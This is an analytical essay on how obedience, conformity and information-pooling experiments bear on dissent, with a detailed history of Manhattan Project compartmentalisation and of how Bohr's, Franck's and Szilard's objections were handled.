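Milgram's most effective way of undermining the experimenter was to have two accomplices, posing as volunteers, refuse to continue. One stopped after the 150-volt shock and the other after 210 volts, and only four of the 40 participants then continued to the end. One participant who stopped told Milgram that he had not considered stopping until he saw the other two stop.

Few participants recognised how much the others had influenced them. Of the 36 who defied the experimenter, 27 said they would have done so anyway, although only 14 of 40 had stopped in the baseline version. Asch's students also denied that their ally had made them independent. Employees who say a colleague's dismissal did not affect their willingness to object could be mistaken in the same way.

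The two peers who refused stayed in the room and were not punished. Milgram thought both facts might have helped participants defy the experimenter, since they risked the two men's disapproval with every further shock and could see that defiance had brought the men few consequences. Dismissal reverses both conditions by removing the objector and imposing a penalty. Milgram did not run a version in which the experimenter punished the peers or sent them away, so his result is strong evidence that an unpunished objector who stays influences others, but only indirect evidence of what happens when an employer removes one.

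One objector may not be enough to lead others to refuse. In Milgram's experiment, 13 of the 40 participants stopped before giving the 210-volt shock, when at most one peer had refused, compared with eight in the baseline version. With groups this small, that difference could easily be chance. Another 12 stopped immediately after the second peer refused. In terms of Granovetter's threshold model, many of these men behaved as though their threshold was two refusals.

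In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) repeated the experiment but stopped it at 150 volts to protect participants. He found that people who saw one person refuse obeyed as often as those who saw nobody refuse. That fits Milgram's figures for a single peer, but Miller, responding to Burger, argues that Burger's and Milgram's procedures differed too much for a clear explanation. A lone ally had a large effect in Asch's experiments, perhaps because his students only had to state what they saw, not defy an order.

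Milgram also reported that when two experimenters of equal status gave contradictory orders, no participant gave a shock beyond the point at which the experimenters disagreed. If this carries over to secret projects, hiding managers' disagreements from staff could matter as much as keeping staff apart from each other.

### Doubts about Milgram's data

Haslam and colleagues note that each version had only 20 or 40 participants. Milgram matched some of the groups for age and occupation but ran the versions one after another over ten months. Recordings also show that the experimenter often departed from the published script and pressed people harder than it allowed. These problems make small differences between versions unreliable, but the difference between 26 and four is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

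A more serious doubt is whether participants believed the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) analyses an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the experiment's 23 versions, participants who fully believed that the learner was in pain gave lower shocks on average. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) quotes Perry as saying that believers were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. It also describes an earlier study of 91 conversations recorded just after the experiments, in which most obedient participants said they had continued because they thought the learner was not being harmed.

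In Milgram's experiments, participants who believed the shocks were harmful were more likely to stop. Those who obeyed had an obvious reason to say afterwards that they hadn't believed it, so their disbelief may have been partly an excuse. If it was genuine, the results are less about blind obedience than about the second step of an objection, seeing what a fact means. In that case, a project could prevent objections by giving its workers a reassuring cover story, even if they weren't obedient.

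*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique, accepts that the situation influenced Milgram's participants but argues that he reported selectively and that others then treated his pessimistic account of human nature as settled. His book left out five of the 23 versions of the experiment. In one little-known version, the learner was a friend or relative of the participant, and only three of 20 participants obeyed fully.

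Later studies support Milgram's basic finding up to 150 volts. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* reports that 70 per cent of Burger's participants were willing to go past that point, compared with 82.5 per cent of Milgram's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Grzyb and Dolinski found that 36 of 40 people in Milgram's standard role went up to 150 volts (*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, 2025). In another 2025 study, Grzyb and colleagues found that obedience depended little on the location or on the reason they gave participants for the experiment. FORRT lists that study as a successful replication of Burger. None of these studies repeated the version in which the participant only reads out the test, so its result still depends on 40 people in the early 1960s.

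### Facts that never come together

Asch and Milgram gave each participant the information he needed to object. Other experiments divide the information among participants, as compartmentalisation does among staff. For example, three engineers might have to decide whether to launch a product or delay it, with every reason carrying equal weight. All three know that it passed its standard tests and that a customer needs it urgently, which are two reasons to launch. Each also knows one reason to delay that the others do not.

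| | Reasons to launch | Reasons to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | Passed tests; urgent need | A seal leaked in the cold |
| Engineer 2 | Passed tests; urgent need | The backup system failed |
| Engineer 3 | Passed tests; urgent need | A supplier changed a material |
| All three together | 2 reasons | 3 reasons |

Each engineer sees two reasons to launch and one to delay, so all three vote to launch. If they had pooled what they knew, they would have voted to delay. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. If the company dismisses Engineer 3 before the meeting, the group loses her fact, and even if the other two share everything they know, they will have as many reasons to launch as to delay.

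Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom had the best record overall. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When the experimenters divided the information so that most members preferred another candidate or the members disagreed, fewer than a quarter of groups chose the best candidate, although members were free to share everything they knew.

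Probability explains part of this. Suppose each engineer has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that all three know comes up about 66 per cent of the time, because any of them can mention it, but a fact that only one knows comes up 30 per cent of the time. The chance that all three reasons for delay come up is less than 3 per cent. The engineers also agree from the start, so they have little reason to keep asking questions.

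Lu, Yuan and McLeod, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with hidden profiles, in which some facts were known to only one member, were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the information. They mentioned far more of the facts that everyone knew than of the unshared facts. Groups that brought out more of the unshared facts tended to make better decisions.

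The eightfold difference can't be assumed to apply to real organisations, because the experimenters deliberately arranged the facts to mislead each member. In a real project, each person's share may well point in the right direction. A real project can also have someone at the centre who receives every report and puts the facts together, though compartmentalisation makes everyone else more dependent on that person. But the groups in these experiments usually failed even though they could talk freely, so need-to-know rules that forbid such discussion should make failure even more likely.

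Dissent can help a group recover the missing facts. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same inferior candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began in disagreement did better, even when no member initially preferred the best candidate, and better still when one member did.

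This result, like Asch's with a mistaken dissenter, gives employers a reason to keep critics whether or not they are right. In the experiment, disagreement made groups discuss the candidates more intensively, which brought out more of what the members knew. But the members really disagreed and had no reason to fear saying so. A manager who asks someone to play devil's advocate, or who has just dismissed the last person who disagreed, might not get the same benefit.

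### Punishing people who report

Economists have studied reporting by paying participants according to what they and others decide. In *Nobody Likes a Rat* (2013), Ernesto Reuben and Matt Stephenson let people lie for money and report lies by other members of their group. When the groups were fixed, enough people reported lies to make lying unprofitable. When groups could choose their members, even those in which nobody lied generally shunned people who had reported lies. Groups then formed in which lying was common and nobody reported it.

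The honest groups' behaviour shows that people may exclude someone who reports misconduct even when they have none of their own to hide. They may dislike informers or expect them to be troublesome. This makes little difference to a critic looking for work, but it weakens the inference that an employer who rejects her is covering something up.

Employers worry that legal protection for whistleblowers will lead poor performers to make false reports to avoid dismissal. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider tested this in *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), an experiment in which employees could report misconduct and prosecutors could investigate it. Some employees had protection based on their beliefs, which was easy to obtain, while others had protection based on the facts, which was harder to obtain. Belief-based protection produced more truthful reports but also more false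 ones. Because the false reports made prosecutors less inclined to investigate, this protection deterred misconduct less than the number of reports would suggest. Fact-based protection reduced these problems.

False reports can discourage prosecutors from investigating. In a hypothetical case, prosecutors receive ten reports, nine of them true, so nearly every investigation finds misconduct. If protection becomes easier to get and they receive 30 reports, 15 of them true, they learn of more misconduct, but half of their investigations find nothing. A prosecutor with a limited budget may then ignore all reports, which leaves honest employees worse off too.

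The experiments therefore give some support to the employers' worry, although they do not show that any particular critic is lying. The stricter rule, which protects only people whose claims turn out to be correct, would also work badly in a compartmentalised project. An engineer who sees only one part of a system may have good reason to believe that it is dangerous but no access to the test that would prove it. If she turned out to be wrong, the rule would leave her unprotected.

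### Careers, equity and state secrecy

Milgram paid his participants $4.50 on arrival and told them the money did not depend on what they did. He had no power to punish them, and most still obeyed. An employer who controls salaries and references might get more obedience, but employees have months to think, consult their families and look for allies. Milgram's participants had to decide within an hour, usually among strangers. Some of Asch's students knew members of the majority, but he did not systematically compare them with the other students.

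Equity, or part-ownership of the company, creates an incentive that these experiments lack. Franzen and Mader paid people for accurate answers, and conformity fell. An engineer with shares in her employer gains if the company succeeds, which may give her a reason to doubt evidence that its product is dangerous. She may also fear losing shares she has not yet earned. A participation fee cannot reproduce either effect, and adding a few francs would not help much.

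State secrecy is even harder to reproduce, because no ethical experimenter could threaten participants with prison, open their letters or stop them from telling a lawyer what they had seen. Asch asked his students to keep the experiment secret so that he could continue using it at the same colleges, and he reported that they did so with great success. But they had little reason to tell anyone and faced no penalty if they did.

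## The Manhattan Project archive: how knowledge was divided

The secrecy around the Manhattan Project began with the physicists themselves. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a few of them, led by Szilard, tried to restrict publication in the spring of 1939, and this self-censorship became fairly complete more than a year later.

Official compartmentalisation began in June 1940, when the government's uranium committee became part of the National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body that modelled its security regulations on those of the Army and Navy. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, these regulations required strict compartmentalisation. The rule had been in place for more than two years when Groves took charge in September 1942. He extended it from research to almost everything the project did, including purchasing.

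### Sites, badges and permissions

Distance helped keep knowledge divided, since the main laboratories and plants were in different states and Groves controlled travel between them. Within a site, a worker's badge showed his level of clearance. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) explains that construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges and learned only what their tasks required. Senior scientists wore white badges and generally knew that the aim was an atomic bomb.

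Managers broke up the blueprints of the production plants so that each person's share revealed as little as possible about the whole. The Army barred manufacturers from making and assembling an item in the same place, and plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Code names made it harder to connect documents. Los Alamos was Site Y, plutonium was 94, and the physicist Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, was A. H. Comas. Censors inspected every letter that entered or left Los Alamos.

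Written agreements governed what one laboratory could tell another. The June 1943 agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos allowed them to exchange information only if it would benefit the work at both places. It named the people who could take part and specified whether they should use formal reports, secret correspondence or visits. Information on the most sensitive matters could be shared only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago. Any exchange outside the agreement needed special permission from Groves or the district engineer, the officer who ran the project's daily administration.

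For example, a Los Alamos chemist might have wanted to know when the first plutonium would arrive from the production reactors. He could not write and ask a friend in Chicago, because the reactors and the project's schedules were on the list of excluded subjects. He would have had to persuade his superiors to seek an exception. If he wanted the date because he was uneasy about the bomb, he would also have had to invent a technical reason for asking.

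Under these rules, security officers could not tell most workers what the secrecy protected, which made the need for it hard to explain. The officers asked workers to accept the restrictions largely on faith, out of patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front.

### Groves's reasons

The project's leaders wanted to keep Germany and its allies ignorant of the work, to avoid prompting them to speed up their own, and to use the bomb with as much surprise as possible. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves explained why he thought compartmentalisation also made people more efficient. Isegoria's blog post *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025) reproduces a passage in which he says he made sure each member understood his own part thoroughly and nothing more. This made them "stick to their knitting", he said. He wrote that the project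 existed to make a specific product, not to satisfy individuals' curiosity.

By this standard of efficiency, a scientist who asked about another team's work was wasting time, even if he was loyal and posed no security risk. That would include a scientist who asked whether another team's reactor was safe.

Robert Norris's biography of Groves, *Racing for the Bomb* (2002), gives a longer list of purposes. These include keeping knowledge from people who might interfere with the work, such as members of Congress and officials elsewhere in the government, and limiting discussion of the bomb's use to a small group. Documents from the time support the first of these. Wellerstein points out that Germany probably could not have stopped the project even if it had known about it, whereas Congress could have cut its funding or forced a public debate, and the project's leaders feared that it would.

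The evidence for the second purpose is less direct. Discussing whether anyone should use the bomb did not help Chicago or Los Alamos do its work, so the June 1943 agreement excluded the subject without having to name it.

### The exception at Los Alamos

Los Alamos had looser rules on sharing information inside its fence. Oppenheimer insisted that scientists could not solve the hardest problems without regular meetings, and Groves gave way. John Manley, one of Oppenheimer's principal assistants, described the meetings in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Manley's Interview (1965)*. About once a week, some 400 people gathered in the evening to hear a colleague report on progress for an hour. Questions could last another hour, and anyone present could offer ideas. Policy was left to smaller meetings, mostly of the division leaders.

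The scientists who attended could therefore learn most of the facts, understand them and discover who shared their worries, but had no part in the decisions. The arrangement also shows that Groves would bend his rule when he thought the bomb depended on it, though he made no similar concession to people whose questions were unlikely to speed up the work.

Edward Condon, a physicist from the Westinghouse Research Laboratories, resigned in 1943 after about a month at Los Alamos, saying that he would be more use to the war effort at Westinghouse. He found the security policy morbidly depressing and compared working under it to attempting an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

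Condon's case is closer to Hirschman's exit than to silencing. He understood the policy, said plainly what was wrong with it and left voluntarily. He objected to the secrecy, which he thought hampered the work, not to the bomb. Los Alamos lost a forceful critic of compartmentalisation, but the scientists kept their meetings because Oppenheimer also wanted them and Groves could not easily replace him. But the restrictive agreement with Chicago came that June, and Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller soon worried that Los Alamos did not have adequate contact with the other laboratories.

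Even at Los Alamos, some staff did not know the purpose of their work. Richard Feynman, then a young theoretical physicist, described one such group in a 1975 talk, *Los Alamos from Below*. The Army had sent technically gifted young soldiers to run punched-card calculating machines without telling them what the numbers meant. They worked slowly until Oppenheimer obtained permission for Feynman to explain the purpose. The soldiers then became excited, worked through the night without supervision and invented better methods. Feynman recalled that they solved nine problems in three months, after taking nine months to solve the previous three.

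That would be nine times the earlier rate, but this is one participant's recollection 30 years later. Feynman had also just taken over the group, and some of the improvement must have come from a new technique he described, which let the soldiers run two or three problems through the machines at once. When the soldiers learned that they were helping to build a bomb, they worked harder, and Feynman mentioned no objections. In this case, secrecy had reduced the soldiers' effort, and there is no sign that it had been holding back dissent.

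### Szilard's argument about delay

Leo Szilard, whom the Army kept under surveillance, made the most detailed wartime case against compartmentalisation. His *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944) set out what he wanted to tell Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office. Szilard wrote that the worst result of the administrators' attitude was that scientists could not discuss the issues adequately with each other. This made it hard for them to form well-founded opinions, and when individuals did reach a firm view, they had no way to put a collective recommendation on record.

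Szilard's main example came from Columbia University, where he and Enrico Fermi were studying fission while Harold Urey worked on separating the isotopes of uranium, which are forms of the element with slightly different masses. From the autumn of 1940, a ban on free discussion between groups kept them from fully comparing their work. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant measurements but did not realise that separated uranium could be used to build a light bomb. The American government learned this from the British in mid-1941. Szilard credited the insight to a handful of British physicists who had been free to discuss both subjects.

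After the war, Szilard told a committee of Congress that the project could have had the bomb 18 months earlier, and he blamed the ban. The dates do not fully support him. Weart places the British discovery, by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, in the spring of 1940, before the ban, so American physicists had already missed the idea while they could still talk. Even if they would have found it the day after the ban began, the ban delayed it by less than a year. A late start can cause further delay, but a loss of 18 months would need some other cause as well.

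Szilard's memorandum also describes objections that failed even though the scientists involved all agreed. In early 1942 the government put someone outside the Chicago laboratory in charge of buying its materials. Scientists at a meeting chaired by Compton unanimously thought this might wreck the project. Nobody recorded their opinion or sent it to Bush, who learned of the problem gradually through separate conversations with Szilard and two other physicists. Later that year a committee moved an experimental reactor from the Chicago area to Tennessee. The laboratory's scientists again all thought this was a mistake, and in Szilard's words it "almost came to an open revolt". The reactor went to Tennessee anyway and started in November 1943, about five months later than Chicago had planned.

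Szilard blamed what he called the exclusion principle, by which authority went to people who knew about the problems only from what others told them. He also described a "question-answer game" between Chicago and du Pont, the chemical company that built the plutonium plant. If du Pont asked what distance between reactors would be safe, the scientists made the most pessimistic assumptions they could and replied ten miles. They would have given a different answer if du Pont had asked them to weigh safety against the time and materials required. A narrow question can therefore produce too much caution as well as too little, and du Pont could then claim that the scientists had recommended the wasteful design.

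Much of this is about who made the decisions, and better-informed scientists might still have lost those arguments. Szilard also had a personal stake, because the project had neglected his own design for a reactor cooled by liquid metal, among other schemes. He gave the plutonium reactors and one of the uranium plants little better than an even chance of working, and both worked. He was not asking for more caution, and wrote that "safety first" had not seemed a sound principle in January 1943, when the outcome of the war was uncertain.

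More moderate critics broadly agreed with him about the delay. In December 1942 Compton suggested exempting more responsible people from compartmentalisation, and Groves's own scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, thought the 1943 rules might prove too strict. The physicist James Franck conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be unrelenting, but said this had wasted talent and time. Senior people heard objections to compartmentalisation itself throughout the war, although the critics mostly lost the argument.

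### Enriched uranium at Oak Ridge

At Oak Ridge, compartmentalisation kept people from knowing about a danger they faced. The plants there were separating uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. When one of its nuclei splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. In a small quantity, most of the neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. Fewer escape when the quantity is larger or when separate containers are closer together. If too few escape, the reaction sustains itself and gives off enough radiation to kill people nearby.

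Water greatly reduces the amount of uranium-235 needed to sustain a chain reaction, because it slows neutrons and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. A bare sphere of the metal must weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a reaction, but less than one kilogram dissolved in water can be enough.

In *Los Alamos from Below*, Feynman recalled that the officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required. They saw no danger because they knew the plant would never hold that much purified material. They did not know about the effect of water, and the workers did not know that the material could be dangerous at all.

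Los Alamos found out because of a different problem. The physicist Emilio Segrè wanted to see how Oak Ridge tested its uranium, since the results were unreliable. The Army at first opposed his visit because it wanted to stop information passing between the sites. While walking through the plant, Segrè saw men wheeling a large container of uranium solution. He asked whether they meant to handle the purified material in the same way, and they said yes.

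Oppenheimer asked Segrè to go through the whole plant at Oak Ridge and note where uranium would accumulate. Two groups at Los Alamos, one of them Feynman's, calculated how much uranium could safely collect in one place, both in solution and as dry powder. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge, where an officer told him that the staff must not learn how neutrons behave. Feynman replied that they could not follow safety rules they did not understand. He added, as Oppenheimer had coached him to, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel in charge thought about it for a few minutes and agreed. Feynman explained the physics, and the engineers changed their design.

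Feynman was a practised storyteller recalling events from 30 years before, so the outline of his story is more trustworthy than the dialogue. By his account, the Army withheld the physics to keep the bomb secret, but its officers did not understand that this put the workers in danger. This is close to Vaughan's structural secrecy. The officers knew how much material a bomb needed, scientists at Los Alamos understood the effect of water, and the workers knew how they moved the containers. Nobody could see the danger without putting these facts together.

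No worker at Oak Ridge could have objected, because none knew of the danger. The warning succeeded because it came from Los Alamos, which the Army could not ignore, and it followed a visit that the Army had tried to prevent. A lone Oak Ridge chemist who suspected the same danger would have had no calculations to support him and no permission to ask Los Alamos for them.

### Keeping Congress out

Members of Congress could have stopped the project, but its leaders told them nothing about it until 1944. The leaders could keep it secret because they used money Congress had already given the War Department for other military engineering. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming year, too much to take from that source without an explanation.

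President Roosevelt therefore had senior officials brief the leaders of both parties. On 18 February the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, went with Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to tell three leaders of the House of Representatives about the science, the cost and the likely power of the bomb. In June, Stimson and Bush briefed four senators. All seven legislators promised their help, and the House leaders agreed to steer the money through committee without revealing its purpose. Congress had 531 seats, and most of the other members accepted their leaders' assurance that the work was secret and essential.

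In late 1943, officials talked Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, out of visiting Oak Ridge. In February 1945 he wrote to Stimson that he had heard of a scheme for "breaking down the atom" and of a substance so powerful that a barrel of it would destroy Berlin, which he found far-fetched. He had also heard of extravagance and waste. According to Wellerstein, he threatened to strike out the project's budget and make the rumours public unless officials told him what was going on.

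Stimson enlisted John Taber, another member of the committee, and together they persuaded Engel not to object on the floor of the House in return for a promised visit to some outlying installations. Stimson and Groves then went to Oak Ridge on 10 April to prepare, in the words of the official record, "for future trouble with Congressmen". In a 1965 interview (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *General Leslie Groves's Interview*), Groves recalled Stimson asking him how to keep a congressman away from the site. In May, Groves guided Engel, Taber and three colleagues around the site for two days, and they came back satisfied that the government had spent the money well.

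Engel's case is the clearest example in this part of the record of officials deliberately stopping an objection. They acted to keep him from raising it in front of other members of the House. They also had an ordinary reason to do so, because a House debate about atomic energy would have revealed to Germany and Japan what the United States was building. Both motives led to the same decision. In exchange, Engel got to see the plant, but only with a guide who had every interest in satisfying him.

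Control of the press kept other members of Congress from learning that a colleague was asking questions. One of Groves's principles for the press was to publish nothing that might attract attention to any phase of the project, according to another passage from his memoir quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information* (2025). Security staff eventually watched some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. In late 1943 a Washington Post columnist wrote that a Senate committee under Harry Truman was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in the state of Washington. The Office of Censorship had the item withdrawn before it spread widely. The item breached security by pointing to the Hanford plant, but it also reported an attempt at oversight.

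### Security or control?

In *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), the historian of science Stanley Goldberg argued that compartmentalisation also helped Groves control the project. According to the Library of Congress, Goldberg had once pictured Groves as a bumbler who worried about procedure, but came to consider him a genius at putting large organisations together. Goldberg thought Groves understood that the scientists' work, though crucial, was only one of many parts that had to fit together. A general who saw the project this way would want physicists to deliver their part and leave the whole to him.

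The simplest alternative is that Groves applied ordinary military security. The rule's history supports this, since civilians adopted it from the Army and Navy in 1940 and Roosevelt demanded "absolute secrecy" in March 1942, six months before Groves arrived. Splitting orders for raw materials made it harder for a spy to work out their purpose and gave Groves little extra power over anyone. There was also real espionage, as counterintelligence officers learned in early 1943 that employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley were passing information to Soviet officials.

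Ordinary security explains less about how Groves organised the people who enforced the rule. Major John Lansdale ran counterintelligence for the project from inside Army intelligence. His officers around the country bypassed their own commanding generals and reported to him, and he reported to Groves. When the War Department decided to decentralise this work from January 1944, Groves moved Lansdale's unit into his own organisation. He believed that he could keep a close watch on security only if he controlled it centrally. Security and personal control are hard to separate as explanations here because Groves did not separate them himself.

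Some uses of the rule had little to do with spies. British officials found that the Americans used compartmentalisation as a pretext for withholding information from them, although the two countries were allies. Officials also cited secrecy when they refused to let Urey's group discuss a cheaper way of making heavy water, a material for reactors, with a chemical firm other than du Pont. Szilard reported that his colleagues suspected du Pont of using its influence to keep competitors out. Their suspicion is weaker evidence than the British experience, because involving another firm really would have increased the number of people who knew.

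Others already saw secrecy as a way of controlling people. In February 1942 the Navy refused Compton a clearance because he had signed petitions it considered too radical. Bush overruled the Navy, arguing that scientists who might be security risks could be safer inside the project, where officials could bind them to secrecy and watch them. If a weapon came close to completion, he thought it might be wise to put practically every American physicist who knew the subject under "thorough control".

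Manley said that Groves trusted Oppenheimer to run Los Alamos and did not interfere in scientific matters there. At the end of the war, Oppenheimer sent Manley to Groves's office in Washington to telephone the news of Hiroshima in a prearranged code. Manley knew the result at about seven in the evening, but Groves would not let him call until 11 the next morning, when Oppenheimer was already hearing it on the radio. Manley thought that Groves was leaving the announcement to the President, as an officer would, although the delay could look like a display of power.

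Goldberg's argument is therefore right about how the work was managed. Groves inherited a security rule and found that it also kept people at their tasks, which he openly said he liked. He found too that it left him as the only person who knew the whole project. The record does not show that he designed the rule to stop his staff from objecting to the bomb. Few had questioned the bomb when he extended the rule in 1942 and 1943, and most of the complaints he heard were about delay.

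### Where an objection would have stopped

The system blocked different steps for different people.

| Group | Learning the facts | Seeing what they mean | Finding others who share the worry | Reaching someone who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most plant workers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked beyond their own team | Through supervisors only |
| Senior scientists at Chicago | Partly open | Mostly open | Open within the laboratory | Slow and irregular |
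| Senior scientists at Los Alamos | Mostly open | Open | Open inside the fence | Mainly through Oppenheimer |
| Most members of Congress | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Had the power themselves |

The great majority of the project's employees could complain about housing or pay, but they could not object to building a bomb because compartmentalisation kept them from knowing that they were building one. Officials intended this ignorance, and fear of espionage is enough to explain why. It also prevented any moral objection from the plants, whether or not anyone had thought of that. How many workers would have objected is unknown, though the example of Feynman's soldiers suggests that it might have been very few.

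The senior scientists knew what they were making, and within a laboratory they could agree among themselves, as the Chicago staff did about the reactor in Tennessee and as some of them did again in their petition of July 1945. But they had difficulty joining with scientists at other sites or getting a shared opinion to the people who made the decisions. Members of Congress could have cut off the money at any time, but almost none of them knew what they were paying for, and the scientists with doubts were not allowed to tell them.

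## The Manhattan Project archive: what became of the scientists' objections

Congress knew almost nothing about the bomb, so scientists who had doubts about it could take them only to the President, the Secretary of War or their advisers. They did so several times between mid-1944 and August 1945. Many of the papers survive, along with notes by the officers who handled them, so historians can trace an objection from its author to the last person it reached.

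### Bohr and the aide-mémoire

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who advised Los Alamos, proposed in 1944 that the United States and Britain tell the Soviet Union about the project before the bomb was ready, without giving away technical details. He hoped an early approach would make international control possible, and feared that the Soviet government would distrust an offer made only after an attack. He put the proposal to Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, in May and to President Roosevelt in August. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge and friend of the President, helped him get the meeting with Roosevelt.

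Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) answered in September with an aide-mémoire, a short record of what they had agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal*, they rejected a suggestion to tell the world about "tube alloys", the British code name for the project. They agreed that they might, "after mature consideration", use a bomb against Japan, with a warning that the bombardment would continue until it surrendered. They also ordered inquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians.

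Bohr had completed all four steps of an objection, and the two people with most power to act heard him and refused. The order for inquiries came with the refusal, so it cannot explain the refusal, but it does suggest that both men took an argument for openness as a sign that its author might leak. They had some grounds for concern, because Frankfurter, a judge with no role in the project, knew enough to raise it with Roosevelt. Bush (1944) noted in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that Roosevelt had apparently professed not to know what Frankfurter was talking about. Bush discussed Bohr with Groves the next day, and both saw little danger of indiscretion about the more secret matters, as Bush told his colleague James Conant in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944).

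Secrecy also cut the President off from advice. In another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), two days later, Bush reported a conversation in which he had complained to Stimson, the Secretary of War, that Roosevelt had negotiated post-war atomic relations with Churchill without consulting the Americans who had studied the subject. The only technical adviser present was Churchill's own, Lord Cherwell. Stimson, who apparently had no copy of the agreement, later asked the British for the text, and Churchill sent him a photograph of it with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

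### The Franck Report

In 1945 Stimson chaired the Interim Committee, which advised the President on atomic policy. The committee concluded on 1 June that the Army should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Ptak (2008) quotes the recommended target, a military installation or war plant with houses around or next to it. The committee's scientific panel consisted of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley.

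Compton briefed his Chicago staff the next day. The briefing led to a flurry of activity, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history. James Franck formed a committee of seven, including Szilard, which finished its report on 11 June. It is unclear how much Compton had told them. The museum says he reported the Interim Committee's conclusions, but Franck's committee wrote about a surprise attack as one possibility and mentioned no decision.

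Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, argued more from the danger of an arms race than from the suffering of the Japanese. They thought secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics. Having more bombs than an enemy would not make the country safe, since an enemy who feared being outnumbered would be tempted to strike first. They thought the best protection was an international agreement with real inspection. A surprise attack would make that agreement much harder to reach, because other countries would not trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. They recommended a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. The United States might still attack Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American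 public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

They also thought an early attack would be even less advisable if no agreement was possible, because it would start the arms race at once. The United States would gain by waiting, since new production methods could give it a large stockpile within five or six years. This part of the argument did not depend on sympathy for Japan or trust in the Soviet Union.

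Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Two days later Compton brought copies to Los Alamos for the other three members of the panel, according to a timeline from Stanford University. The panel gave its opinion on 16 June. Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* reproduces passages in which the four men said that scientists disagreed and that they themselves leaned towards immediate military use. They could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". The Interim Committee confirmed its earlier conclusion on 21 June.

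Officials therefore rejected the Franck Report's objection after hearing a weakened form of it. The panel told them that supporters of a demonstration wanted to outlaw atomic weapons and feared for the American position in later negotiations. It left out the argument for delay, which might have appealed to people who thought such negotiations hopeless. The panel also judged a demonstration by whether it would end the war, whereas Franck's committee had proposed one mainly to prevent an arms race. Szilard's complaint about decisions made at second hand applied to most of the Interim Committee.

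The Army later censored the report. In January 1946, while Congress was debating whether civilians or soldiers should control atomic energy, Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the report, asked for permission to publish it. The Manhattan Project's officers required eight changes, which *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) traces in the files. Three of the changes had a plausible technical reason. Two of these removed references to thorium, a potential source of bomb material that Groves was secretly trying to buy up. The third changed "a million times more destructive" to "a thousand", probably because the larger figure hinted at a hydrogen bomb.

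The other five changes were political. The censors cut a statement that the way the world learned of the bomb might be of "fateful importance". They inked over another sentence so heavily that Wellerstein deciphered it only in 2014. It expressed the fear that early, unannounced use might make other nations see the United States as "a nascent Germany" (he is not certain of the word "nascent"). These changes did not affect the 1945 decision, but they are good evidence that the project's officers used secrecy rules to remove opinions as well as secrets.

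### Szilard's petitions

Szilard had also tried to reach the President in the spring of 1945 through James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. Byrnes refused to pass on Szilard's memorandum, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Then the Army suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos. Szilard inferred from this security measure that a test must be near, and decided that the scientists should put their moral objections on record.

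On 3 July Szilard (1945), in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman not to use them in the present phase of the war. He collected 59 signatures at Chicago. The next day he sent copies to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Szilard (1945), in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, admitted that the chance of influencing events might be small, but pointed out that many people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting under the Nazis, even though protest would have risked their lives and liberty. He thought the scientists risked only the displeasure of those in charge. That same day Groves (1945), in *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, asked Cherwell for information about Szilard's discretion.

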